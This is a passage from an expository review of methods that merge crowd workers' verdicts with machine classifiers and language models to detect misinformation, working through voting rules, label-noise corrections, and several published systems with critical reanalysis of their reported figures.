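Model First reduces the ten workers' votes to one, with their level of agreement as its confidence, then combines it with the three models' predictions in a weighted vote. Worker First instead adds the three models' majority verdict to the ten workers' votes as an eleventh vote. Meta Vote forms every possible subgroup of two or more voters (8,178 subgroups for thirteen voters) and takes both a simple and a weighted vote in each. The final verdict is the majority of all these results.

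| | True-or-false accuracy | Six-way accuracy | Average distance from PolitiFact, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models only, majority | 70.0% | 32.5% | 1.09 |
| Crowd only, majority | 81.6% | 42.5% | 0.98 |
| Both, majority | 79.1% | 40.8% | 0.96 |
| Both, median | 79.1% | 44.1% | 0.78 |
| Model First | 77.5% | 42.5% | 0.90 |
| Worker First | 80.0% | 38.3% | 1.02 |
| Meta Vote | 87.5% | 40.0% | 1.03 |

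On the true-or-false scale, six of the seven combinations did worse than the crowd alone. The plain majority vote was right on 95 statements, compared with 98 for the crowd. The models could affect this vote only when the workers split five to five, or six to four with all three models agreeing with the four, and in those cases they introduced more errors than they corrected.

The models have even less influence under Worker First. With two possible answers, their single vote can only break a five-to-five tie. The rule was right on 96 statements, so the models evidently broke ties slightly less accurately than the method used for the crowd alone.

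Meta Vote was right on 105 of the 120 statements, seven more than the crowd. Whether chance could explain this lead depends on how many statements the two labeled differently. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if Meta Vote was right on eight of nine such statements, but not if it was right on nine of eleven. Zeng and colleagues also compared seven rules on the same statements, and the best score of seven tends to overstate that rule's accuracy.

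It is also unclear why Meta Vote should work. The majority of the subgroups' simple votes will nearly always match the majority of the whole group, so any improvement must come from the weighted votes or from how the rule handles ties. But a weighted vote of the whole group was right on only 76.6% of statements, and Meta Vote brought no gain when applied to the crowd alone (81.6%) or the models alone (69.2%).

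Meta Vote's six-way verdicts offer some evidence that the models contributed something. When the six ratings are reduced to true and false, the merged verdicts flagged 37 of the 60 false statements, seven more than the crowd alone, and both flagged 3 true ones. This may be because the models were less likely than the workers to rate a statement true. The result comes from the same rule applied to the same statements, so it is not an independent confirmation.

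On PolitiFact's exact six-way scale, Meta Vote was less accurate than the crowd. The median got the most statements right, 53 to the crowd's 51, and was also closest to PolitiFact's ratings on average. No rule beat the crowd's best accuracy on both scales.

Zeng and colleagues also tested how much a few bad answers would reduce accuracy by replacing individual judgments and recalculating. With three to five judgments replaced, the accuracy of most rules fell close to zero. Random answers would have left the true-or-false accuracy near 50%, so the replacements must have been systematically wrong. On the true-or-false scale, the weighted vote lost less accuracy than the other rules when a few judgments were replaced. On the six-way scale, the mean was the most stable rule but had the lowest initial accuracy, at 28.3%.

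These results are weak evidence about merging a crowd's verdicts with a current model's. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa had to judge each statement only from its text, while the workers could search the web. A stronger model might deserve more weight than the crowd, and it is unclear whether the crowd would then add anything.

### A weaker crowd and a stronger model

Kolluri, Liu and Murthy (2022), in *COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, found that their best model was much more accurate than the crowd. They collected 7,051 items about COVID-19 from July and August 2020, and 756 Prolific workers in the United States cast 31,441 votes on them, about four and a half per item. The crowd was right on about 73% of the items, and the workers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43). The best model, a version of BERT fine-tuned on COVID-19 news, was right on 96.55%.

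The model and the crowd agreed on 4,906 items, or 69.58%, and 98.59% of those shared labels were right. That is about two percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on all items, but it excludes the nearly one-third of items on which the two disagreed. The published figures imply that the model was also right on about 92% of those 2,145 items, so using the crowd's verdicts instead would have introduced many errors.

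The odds rule predicts these results closely. The model's odds of being right were 0.9655 / 0.0345 = 28, and the crowd's were 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7. Multiplying them gives a 98.7% chance that a label is right when the two agree. Dividing the model's odds by the crowd's gives a 91% chance that the model is right when they disagree. This close match suggests that the model and this crowd made mostly independent mistakes.

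The crowd was therefore useful for flagging the model's possible mistakes, even though its verdicts were not good enough to replace the model's. About 174 of the model's 243 mistakes were among the items on which the crowd disagreed. If fact-checkers reviewed all 2,145 of those items, they would find one mistake for every twelve checks and raise overall accuracy to about 99%. The operator would still have to pay for four or five votes on every item, and the model's own confidence score might have found many of the same mistakes for free.

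Kolluri and colleagues also report a much more surprising result. They blended the model's probability that an item was true with the share of workers who called it true:

blended score = a × model's probability + (1 − a) × share of "true" votes

When the classifier's weight, *a*, was set to 0.9, leaving the crowd's votes a weight of only 10%, the reported accuracy for one model rose from 42.6% to 99.1%. This model was a small neural network trained on celebrity gossip, which explains its low initial accuracy.

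The claimed improvement is very hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. Out of every 100 items, the model was wrong on 57.4 and the blend on 0.9. Any average of the model's and the crowd's verdicts is wrong when both lean the wrong way, so the crowd must have been right on at least 56.5 of the items the model missed, or 98% of them. The crowd was right on only 73 items in total, so it could have been right on at most 16.5 of the 42.6 items the model got right, or 39%. Workers who never saw the model's output would have had to be nearly perfect on the items it missed and worse than guessing on the items it got right.

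Because the votes have a small weight, even a unanimous vote can change the blended label only if the model's probability is between 0.444 and 0.556. Almost all of the model's mistakes would also have had to fall within this range.

The reported agreement between the crowd and the models also rules out the blend's 99.1% accuracy, if the reported range covers the gossip model. Kolluri and colleagues found that the crowd and the models agreed on between 39.24% and 69.58% of items, depending on the model. The blend could have reached 99.1% only if the crowd and the gossip model agreed on at most 17.4% of items. If they agreed on at least 39.24%, both were wrong on at least 11.8%, and no blend could have been right on more than about 88%.

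The results for other weights are just as odd. This model's accuracy rises from 80.4% to 88.9%, 98.1% and 99.1% as the weight on the votes falls from 70% to 50%, 30% and 10%, but drops to 42.6% without any votes. A calculation error seems far more likely than a real gain of 56 points from giving the votes a 10% weight, so the 99.1% is not reliable evidence for merging.

Even the best model may have reached its 96.55% without being able to judge truth. Kolluri and colleagues took the true items from news outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and *The Washington Post*, assuming that everything these outlets published was true. The false items came from a database of fact-checks run by the journalism institute Poynter. One of the false items reads "This video shows a woman eating a bat soup in Wuhan", which is how a fact-checker describes a claim. One of the true items is a headline about an England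 cricket captain. A model could separate many such items by format alone, much as Verma's classifiers learned Reuters' house style.

Unlike the model, the workers were not trained on the two formats, so part of the gap between 73% and 96.55% may come from this shortcut. The shortcut may also explain why the model's mistakes were so independent of the crowd's. The best accuracy on a second collection of 30,630 items was 94.56%. This collection took its true items from different outlets, but it cannot rule out the shortcut because its false items also came from Poynter.

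### Users' replies and reports as votes

Social media users give their opinions of posts for free when they reply to or report them. *Combining Crowd and Machine Intelligence to Detect False News on Social Media* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called CAND that treats these reactions as crowd judgments and merges them with machine judgments based on features of the news.

CAND does this without reference labels. A similar, earlier method in *Unsupervised Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Yang, Shu and colleagues, 2019) treats the truth of each story and the credibility of each user as unknown and estimates them together from users' reactions. The Dawid-Skene algorithm does much the same with paid workers' answers. CAND adds machine judgments to the evidence. In effect, such a system applies the odds rule while estimating each source's reliability from its agreement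 with the others.

The approach avoids waiting for fact-checkers, which matters most when a rumour is new. But it assumes that judgments are correlated only because each depends on whether the post is true. Users read each other's replies, and friends share the same beliefs, so ten replies may provide much less evidence than ten independent judgments would.

Wei and colleagues tested CAND on data from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, where it outperformed the methods they compared it with. They also report that it was robust in tests against deliberate manipulation. A plausible reason is that people who post misleading replies cannot directly change the classifier's judgment of the article, so their replies conflict with that judgment and CAND gives them less weight. An attacker who also wrote the article in a style that fooled the classifier would remove much of this protection. Wei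 and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2019, before language models could write large numbers of convincing replies, so the result may not hold against today's attacks.

Newer research supports the general idea of weighting people without reference labels. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) studies the system in which X users rate notes that other users attach to posts. It estimates how strongly each rater responds to a note's quality rather than its politics. Weighting raters accordingly made the estimates settle faster and made them harder to manipulate.

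Chai, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Fake News on Social Media*, tried to account better for uncertainty when merging verdicts. Their system, RAHI, estimates how reliable the machine and the crowd are on each item, so it can assign different levels of certainty to two items with the same score.

RAHI runs a BERT classifier several times on the same text, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. If the outputs vary widely, the prediction is less reliable. RAHI also gives each user in the crowd a weight based on past performance. A correct judgment earns one point divided by the share of users who judged that item correctly, so it earns 5 points if 20% were right and 1.25 if 80% were. A user's starting weight is their total points divided by the number of items they commented on. RAHI then adjusts these weights using reference labels.

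The crowd's score is the weighted share of users who doubt a post, and its uncertainty shrinks as more users comment. For a score of 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.19 with four users and 0.04 with a hundred. A small neural network takes the crowd's and the classifier's scores, along with their standard deviations, and produces a merged score with its own measure of uncertainty.

However, the training rule does little to make the network favour the more certain source. RAHI draws samples from the machine's range of possible scores and from the crowd's, then fits a single bell curve to all the samples. If it draws the same number from each, the centre of the curve is the plain average of the two scores. The verdict depends on this centre, and the uncertainty in either score affects only the curve's width.

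Suppose the classifier gives a post a score of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and four users produce a score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.18. The simple average is 0.60, which means "fake". Weighting each score by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, a common way to combine uncertain estimates, would give 0.43 and the verdict "true", because the classifier's score is less uncertain and so counts for more.

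Chai and colleagues tested RAHI on 1,900 Weibo posts with 9,697 comments from 1,702 users. It classified 89.84% of the test items correctly, compared with 87.50% for its classifier alone and 74.22% for its crowd alone. Soft voting, which averages the classifier's and crowd's probabilities, scored 89.06%. Most of the published accuracies are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test set of 128 items. If so, RAHI beat the classifier by three items and soft voting by one. A one-item difference is no evidence that RAHI is better than soft voting, and a near tie is expected given RAHI's training rule.

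RAHI's accuracy over time also fits this explanation. In the first minutes after publication, when posts had few comments, it was less accurate than the machine alone. It showed a clear advantage only after an hour. Chai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the shortage of comments and argue that posts with few reactions matter less. But a system that gave proper weight to uncertainty should have relied on the machine until more comments arrived.

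About 82% of the Weibo users' comments supported the news, although half of the items were fake, and a simple majority vote was right on only 58.59% of the test items. Three experts had to read the comments and decide whether each user supported or opposed the news. A working system would need a model for that step, and the model's mistakes would make the crowd's score less accurate.

### Whether the combination beats its better half

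In these experiments, a merged system could look good or bad depending on what it was compared with. Zeng and colleagues' majority vote beat the models by nine points but did worse than the crowd. A merged system should be judged against the better of its two sources, because an operator could use that source alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Combinations of humans and AI performed better than humans alone (average g of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (average g of −0.23).

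The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs, and the interface was the same. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

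Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI. AI agents searched for and analysed the research, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations again did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (−0.35). Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. The human checks on the automated analysis were small, but the close match with the earlier result makes a large error less likely.

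These averages apply only indirectly to merging, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. That person might ignore good advice or follow bad advice. A formula can use the same weights every time, and it can give the crowd no weight on posts where the crowd would make the verdict less accurate. With enough reference labels to choose those weights well, a merged system should rarely do much worse than the crowd or the classifier alone, whichever is better.

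A badly chosen formula can still do worse than the crowd alone. Zeng and colleagues' crowd was more accurate than the models, the situation in which Vaccaro and colleagues found gains, yet six of the seven formulas did worse than the crowd on the true-or-false scale. Most of them weighted the models' votes without checking how much weight those votes deserved.

Abels and Lenaerts report a more encouraging result for mixed crowds of people and language models. They used real headlines and altered versions that swapped one demographic group for another. For example, they swapped "men" and "women" in a headline reporting that men were more likely than women to say they were financially better off than a year before. People in an earlier experiment had rated how likely each headline was to be genuine, and Abels and Lenaerts gave 18 language models the same task. They then formed groups of 2 to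 16 members from people, models or both.

Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but people's answers were more diverse. Averaging several models could make their biases worse, because the models tended to share them. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, and their biases were negligible. The best methods learned how much weight to give each member on each headline subject (age, gender or ethnicity), so a person or model with a bias on one subject could still contribute on another.

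The odds rule shows why a less accurate person can be worth adding. A person who is right 65% of the time and makes independent mistakes changes the odds by a factor of 1.9, enough to overturn the model's verdict when its confidence is below 65%. A second copy of the model that always gives the same answer adds no information and should leave the odds unchanged. Consistent with this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that when panels of three to seven language models judged debates about scientific and technological claims, adding more models did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

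The headline experiment, however, measured whether people and models could guess which version of a headline was real, on topics chosen because stereotypes could mislead them. It did not test fact-checking. Learning separate weights also requires reference labels, and the useful categories would be harder to define on social media.

Crowd votes can help less when the classifier is a strong current model. A crowd that is right 82% of the time, like the best recent Prolific crowd, changes the odds by a factor of about 4.6. It can therefore overturn a label only when the model's confidence is below 82%, which is probably rare when a model such as GPT-5.4 judges familiar claims. In the local rumour about Millbrook's water, the worker who found the health department's notice had evidence that could outweigh the other workers and the model together, but a rule that only counts votes would give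 that worker the same weight as someone who guessed.

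## Crowd answers as training labels and as inputs to the model

Besides counting workers' answers as votes on a post, an operator can use them to train the classifier or give them to the classifier as evidence about the post it is screening. The operator pays for training labels once, but has to buy new answers for every post screened if the classifier uses them as evidence. Suppose each answer costs 20 cents. Collecting five answers on each of 10,000 training posts costs $10,000, while collecting three answers on every post screened costs $600,000 per million posts.

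Using crowd answers as inputs costs more than using them only as training labels, but it gives the classifier new information about each post. Training labels only cover past posts, and the operator has to buy more of them when the topics change.

### What wrong labels teach a classifier

Suppose workers mislabel 20% of the training posts at random, true and false ones alike. In a group of similar posts of which 95% are false, they will label 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% as false. For any error rate e,

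share labeled false = e + (1 − 2e) × share actually false.

If the rate of random errors in the crowd's labels, e, is below one half, a group of mostly false posts still gets mostly "false" labels, so a classifier with enough data learns the right answer, but its confidence is too low. When e is 20%, even a perfectly trained classifier gives no post a score above 0.80, so a system that sends every post scoring below 0.90 to the crowd sends all of them. An operator who knows e can correct a score s by computing (s − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 0.77 back into 0.95.

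Random errors also increase the amount of data needed. An error rate of e shrinks the difference between the labels of true and false posts by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the classifier needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labeled posts. If workers are right 75% of the time, it takes about four posts with one answer each to match one perfectly labeled post. A majority of five independent workers is wrong on only about 10% of posts, but matching one perfect label still takes about 1.6 posts with five answers each, or eight answers. When unlabeled posts are plentiful and errors are random, it is therefore more cost-effective to label many posts once than fewer posts five times.

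Crowd workers' errors are often one-sided. When its six-way verdicts were reduced to true or false, the Prolific crowd had labeled half of the false statements and 5% of the true ones as false. With training labels like these, the share of posts labeled false would be 0.05 + 0.45 × the share actually false. Even if every post in a group were false, only half would be labeled false, so a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would never score a post above 0.50 for "false" and would flag nothing at the usual cutoff. It would still rank the posts correctly, and lowering the cutoff to 0.275 would correct for the label errors.

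Both corrections assume that workers are equally likely to mislabel any false post, and equally likely to mislabel any true one. They don't help when errors depend on a post's content. If most workers believe a rumor, the classifier learns to treat the rumor's wording as a sign of truth, and more labels from the same crowd only make the classifier more confident.

### When agreement did not rescue the labels

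Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, describe crowd labels that were too poor to use. They wanted to sort posts about corruption on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo by topic rather than truth, separating accusations against specific officials from general comments. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short Chinese test labeled 3,000 posts for five cents each. Two workers judged every post, and the researchers accepted a label only if both workers agreed.

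Predictions from models trained on the crowd's labels were "far inferior" to those from models trained on experts' labels, though the researchers give no figures. Experts who checked some of the crowd's labels also found mistakes, and the team dropped the crowd's labels from its analysis.

The agreement rule should have removed most random errors. If two independent workers are each right 75% of the time, 90% of the labels they agree on are right. Either these workers were much less accurate than that or they made the same mistakes. Under the experts' coding rules, for instance, a post that names a notorious official only as an example counts as a general comment, so two workers who both look for names would agree on the wrong label. Xia and colleagues suspect that the workers did not understand the subject well enough in Chinese, and admit that they themselves found some posts hard to label.

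The task was difficult even with expert labels. Of the five standard non-neural classifiers trained on these labels, four missed between 36% and 49% of the accusations, and the fifth missed all of them. The researchers then set each classifier's cutoff so that it missed fewer than 20% of the accusations, but at those cutoffs the classifiers mislabeled 19% to 33% of the general comments.

### Learning the workers' mistakes along with the task

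The usual approach is to merge the workers' answers into one label per post, by majority vote or the Dawid-Skene algorithm, and then train on those labels. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, train the network on the individual answers instead.

An extension of Dawid-Skene uses the network's current score as each post's starting probability of being false, whereas the original algorithm starts every post with the same probability. Suppose the network gives a post a 70% chance of being false, and the only worker to judge it flags 60% of false posts and 5% of true ones. If this worker answers "false", the probability rises to 97%. If the answer is "true", it falls only to 50%, because this worker misses 40% of false posts. The network then trains on the new probabilities, the algorithm re-estimates the workers' error rates, and both steps repeat.

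Updating the workers' error rates after every small batch of posts leaves too little evidence about each worker, but updating them only after the network has finished training takes a lot of computation. Updating once per pass through the data usually worked, though the best schedule varied between datasets.

Rodrigues and Pereira's crowd layer avoids this problem by learning the task and the workers' error patterns in a single training run. The network outputs probabilities for "true" and "false", and an extra layer uses a small table of numbers for each worker to convert them into a prediction of that worker's answer. Training compares the prediction with the worker's actual answer and adjusts both the table and the network. If a worker often calls false posts true, training adjusts that worker's table to reflect this, and the worker's "true" answers have less influence on the network.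 After training, the operator removes the extra layer and uses the network alone.

In one test, Rodrigues and Pereira simulated five annotators who labeled 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats:

| Annotator | Dogs labeled correctly | Cats labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% |

Annotator 3 guesses, and annotator 4 calls nearly everything a dog. At these rates, a majority vote would be right on 93% of the dogs but only 75% of the cats, and a network trained on it would learn to label too many cats as dogs. Weighting each answer by the annotator's true error rates would raise accuracy on the cats and leave both animals at about 91%. The crowd layer is meant to get close to that result without being given the rates in advance.

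The layer matched or beat more complicated methods on both simulated data and real answers from Mechanical Turk. The real tasks were classifying images, predicting numerical scores for texts and finding names in text. Judging whether posts are true may be harder, because workers' errors are less likely to be independent.

The layer can also learn the wrong thing. If workers call many false posts true, the network could learn to label those posts correctly while the tables record that the workers are too trusting. It could also learn to repeat the workers' mistakes, in which case the tables would record that they are accurate. Either way, the model might predict the workers' answers equally well. Rodrigues and Pereira push training toward a sensible solution by starting every table as if its worker made no mistakes. They warn that the method fails if the vast majority of workers answer randomly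 or maliciously.

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that under certain conditions this type of training can recover both the workers' error patterns and the correct classifier, even when the data are limited and each worker has labeled only some of the items. The method cannot help with a rumor that every worker believes, because nothing in their answers would distinguish it from a true story. To detect such rumors, the operator needs some reference labels from outside the crowd.

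As with Dawid-Skene, error rates are hard to estimate for workers who judge only a few posts, so an operator might use one table of error rates for a group of similar workers.

### Choosing which posts to label

Workers charge the same for a label whether or not it improves the classifier, so active learning aims to select posts whose labels will improve it. The operator trains the classifier on a small labeled set, uses it to choose the next posts for workers to label, retrains it on the new labels, and repeats. The simplest selection rule is to pick the posts with scores closest to 0.50. Another is to train several versions of the classifier and pick the posts on which they disagree.

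Routing also sends uncertain posts to workers, but its purpose is to label those particular posts correctly, while active learning aims to improve the labels of other posts. Suppose the classifier is 52% confident about a post on a lost dog and 70% confident about a health claim that appears in 5,000 posts. The classifier is less certain about the lost dog, but labeling that post would help with little else. The health claim is a much better choice for active learning because it accounts for an expected 1,500 wrong labels. A batch of 100 posts should also cover many different claims, because 100 versions of one rumor improve the classifier little more than a few would.

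Posts that are hard for the classifier to label may also be hard for workers, so labels from active learning can contain more errors than labels on randomly chosen posts. Like routing, choosing posts by confidence misses those that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

A sensible compromise is to spend part of the budget on a random sample. The operator needs one anyway to measure accuracy and set the routing threshold, because a set of unusually hard posts has the wrong base rate and makes the classifier look less accurate than it is.

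### Four questions about every article

Shabani, Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *SAMS*, used workers' answers as inputs. The name stands for source, author, message and spelling. Workers on the platform Microworkers opened each article and answered four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the article have a source?
- Does it have an author?
- Is its message clear, unbiased and balanced?
- Is the spelling correct?

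One worker each from the United States, Europe and Asia judged every article, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm merged their answers. The classifier received four extra inputs alongside the article's word frequencies, its length and automatic measures of tone, such as subjectivity. A trained annotator also spent about 30 hours answering the questions for every article.

The test used 530 articles about COVID-19, 266 false and 264 true. Shabani's thesis gives the F1 scores for four classifiers, none of them neural:

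| Inputs | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 76.4 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| Words, tone and length | 82.2 | 80.6 | 87.6 | 91.5 |
| The same, plus the annotator's answers | 87.8 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| The same, plus the crowd's answers | 87.1 | 83.7 | 94.7 | 93.6 |

This experiment included a test without the crowd. Shabani and colleagues report an improvement of up to 7.1 points, the gain for gradient boosting. But an operator without a crowd would have used the random forest, so the practical gain is 3.2 points (from 91.5 to 94.7), or about 17 fewer mistakes on 530 articles. The crowd's lead over the trained annotator is about eight articles and could easily be chance. Still, ordinary workers seem good enough for questions this simple.

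It is less clear why the answers helped. The texts averaged only about 34 words, but workers could follow a link to the original page, so some of the gain may come from their seeing more of the article. The most important input was the answer to the question about the message. That answer may largely reflect whether the worker believed the story, since someone who thinks a story is false is unlikely to call it clear and unbiased. Asking the same workers directly whether each article was true would have been a useful comparison.

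Measures of tone and length alone raised the random forest's score by 13.6 points, so the true and false articles probably differed in style as well as truth. Shabani acknowledges that the collection was small and drew on a limited range of sources. The questions are also less useful now, because anyone writing a false story in 2026 can get flawless spelling from a language model and invent an author. A current language model could probably answer all four questions from the page, leaving little for workers to do.

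*A Collaborative Intelligence Approach to Fighting COVID-19 False News*, a follow-up on Chinese news by Liu, Shabani and colleagues, reported much higher accuracy. Two trained annotators scored each article on the same four criteria, and a logistic regression that used only these scores classified 244 of 247 test articles correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the annotators' training, but that explanation is doubtful because the links for false articles led to a page with an expert's debunking. Annotators who opened those links to check the source would have seen the verdict.

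### Workers who supply facts and logic

The answers in SAMS apply only to the article they describe, but HC-COVID, a system from 2022, uses facts that can help with many posts. Mechanical Turk workers helped turn fact-checks and medical papers into short statements such as "bleach – does not cure – COVID-19", which can help with every post that recommends drinking bleach. The system joined these statements into a knowledge graph, a network that links substances, diseases and other things by the relations between them. To judge a post, the model searches the graph for relevant statements, which it can also show to readers as an explanation.

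Reading medical papers is hard for people without training, though. Kou, Shang and colleagues (*Crowd, Expert & AI*, 2022) therefore gave workers an easier task in a later system, CEA-COVID. Workers assume a post is true and restate its logic in plain words. A worker can write "Ethylene oxide somehow damages human DNA" without knowing what ethylene oxide is.

The model finds the most relevant fact in its knowledge graph and measures how similar it is to the worker's restatement, on a scale from −1 to 1. During training, a penalty pushes this similarity toward 1 if the post is true and toward −1 if it is misleading:

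penalty = |similarity − target|, where the target is 1 for true posts and −1 for misleading ones.

If the graph contains the fact that ethylene oxide does not affect human DNA, the model should learn that the restatement contradicts this fact and that the post is misleading. When the match is unclear, a medical expert decides whether the restatement or the fact in the graph is true. If the restatement is true, it replaces the fact. The finished model classifies a post using only the post and the graph, so operators don't have to pay workers for every new post.

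Kou and colleagues tested the system on two public collections, COVIDRumor (5,279 items) and CONSTRAINT (10,700 items). They built the graph from 1,132 fact-checking articles and 247 medical papers. For each collection, three Mechanical Turk workers restated each of 2,000 posts. The five experts had all scored full marks on a 50-question exam about health and COVID-19.

| System | People involved | F1 on COVIDRumor | F1 on CONSTRAINT |
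|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-RNN | none | 0.887 | 0.911 |
| BertCOVID | none | 0.874 | 0.888 |
| HC-COVID | workers | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| ExpertLoop | workers and experts | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| CEA-COVID | workers and experts | 0.911 | 0.950 |

CEA-COVID beat the best system without human input by 2.4 points on one collection and 3.9 on the other. But the other two systems that used workers did worse than both systems that used none. HC-COVID's crowdsourced facts may have made its verdicts easier to explain, but HC-COVID was no more accurate in this test than a BERT model alone. ExpertLoop is a general method in which experts check workers' uncertain labels. On COVIDRumor it barely beat flagging every post, which would score about 0.81. ExpertLoop used the same workers and experts as CEA-COVID, so Kou and colleagues conclude that CEA-COVID did better because of how it uses people's input.

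The knowledge graph may explain much of the model's performance. Many of its facts come from fact-checks, so the model may sometimes have been matching a post to an existing verdict, as the crowd workers did when they found PolitiFact's ratings online.

Kou and colleagues also varied the share of crowd tasks from 0% to 100%. Performance levelled off as the share grew, which they attribute to repetition among the posts, so an operator might need far fewer than 2,000 restated posts. Each restatement took 61 seconds, compared with 119 seconds for HC-COVID's task and 142 for ExpertLoop's, and 2.9% of the answers were invalid, less than half the rate for either of the other tasks. All 6,000 restatements for one collection would take about 102 hours and cost roughly $860 at $8.50 an hour. The last answers arrived after about 21 hours, but this delay matters little when the answers are used for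 training.

### Weighing articles, sources and workers together

Workers can also label the position a news article takes on a claim, such as whether the article supports or disputes it. *An Interpretable Joint Graphical Model for Fact-Checking From Crowds* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) presents a probabilistic model that links a claim's truth, each article's position, each source's reputation and each worker's reliability. The claims and articles came from an existing collection called Emergent, and Mechanical Turk workers labeled the articles' positions. Nguyen and colleagues published the 13,000 labels they gathered.

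An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Workers report that two articles support a claim and one disputes it. The supporting articles come from sites that are right 55% of the time, and the third comes from an outlet that is right 90% of the time. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand and the sources make independent mistakes, the odds that it is false are

0.90/0.10 × 0.45/0.55 × 0.45/0.55 = 6.0,

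or 86%. Counting articles would have given the opposite verdict. The model has to estimate the sources' accuracy itself, along with the workers' reliability. If a usually careless worker reported the third article's position, the model would also give that report less weight.

Modeling everything together improved the predictions. Nguyen and colleagues also developed a way to fit the model that was faster than a method based on random sampling and only modestly less accurate. In a small user study, explanations of the model's predictions increased people's satisfaction and trust, though greater trust is only an advantage when the model is right.

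This division of labor suits crowd workers, who only have to understand what an article says. But it only works if someone has already written about the claim, and there might be no articles to read for the first post about Millbrook's water.

### Adding a language model

The systems described so far required workers to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no or a position on a claim, but a language model can process whatever a worker writes. *Tripartite Intelligence* (Zhang, Zong and colleagues, 2024) combined a neural network, a language model and human input to detect misinformation about public health. Some of the same researchers later developed SynthX, which also uses people's written explanations.

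In *Empowering LLMs to Synthesize AI and Human Intelligence*, Zong, Zhang and Wang (2025) combine a neural network, crowd workers and a language model in SynthX. The neural network classifies posts quickly and accurately, the crowd workers supply context and readable explanations, and the language model contributes background knowledge. The language model also combines the verdicts and explanations from all three into one result through a series of prompts. A statistical method and the language model together estimate how reliable each source's verdicts are. On real social media posts, SynthX was more accurate and produced better explanations than the systems Zong and colleagues compared it with.

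A language model that reads the explanations could give more weight to the Millbrook worker who found the health department's notice, because only that worker's explanation cites a document. But a well-written explanation that cites a nonexistent document could also fool the model, so the system would need to open the link and check.

Once a system can do that, it can probably search for the notice on its own. SynthX dates from June 2025, before models such as GPT-5.4. An operator could test whether the workers are still worth paying by running a current model with web search on the same new posts, with and without the workers' explanations.

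## Crowd workers who see or use an AI's answer

Routing and merging improve on the model alone only if workers can be right when the model is wrong. A worker who repeats the model's label can't correct it, whether the operator put the label on the screen or the worker got it privately from a chatbot.

Suppose a system sends 100 posts to the crowd, and the model has labeled 65 of them correctly. Five workers judge each post. They copy the model's label 40% of the time and otherwise judge independently, with 75% accuracy. On a post that the model mislabeled, each worker has only a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% chance of being right, so the majority usually repeats the mistake.

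| Share of answers copied | Mistakes corrected, out of the model's 35 | Crowd verdicts right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 90 |
| 20% | 24 | 85 |
| 40% | 14 | 78 |
| 60% | 6 | 70 |
| All | 0 | 65 |

Copying has a small benefit, because the crowd overturns fewer of the model's correct labels. At 60% copying, the crowd confirms 64 of the 65 correct labels, compared with 58 without copying, but it also corrects 25 fewer of the model's mistakes.

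At 60% copying, the crowd's accuracy would fall by 20 percentage points, but an operator might not notice because the crowd would look more reliable. Two workers would agree on 74% of posts, compared with about 63% when everyone judges independently.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google DeepMind, measured what workers can add when they judge claims without seeing an AI's answers. They built an AI fact-checker with web search and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. These sentences are not social media posts, but checking them is a similar problem. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of workers from Prolific was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the workers on 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the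 AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

### Following the model into its mistakes

Workers who see a model's answer tend to follow it. Xu and colleagues compared workers with and without a language model's help and found that the model's wrong labels misled workers. Seeing the model's output also made workers overestimate how truthful statements were, which is unwelcome because crowds already tend to be too trusting.

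Workers who made mistakes because they relied on the model reported lower confidence in those answers. An operator could collect confidence ratings and send low-confidence answers to someone who has not seen the model's label. Workers also used the model in different ways, so an average effect may hide some who ignored it and others who always copied it.

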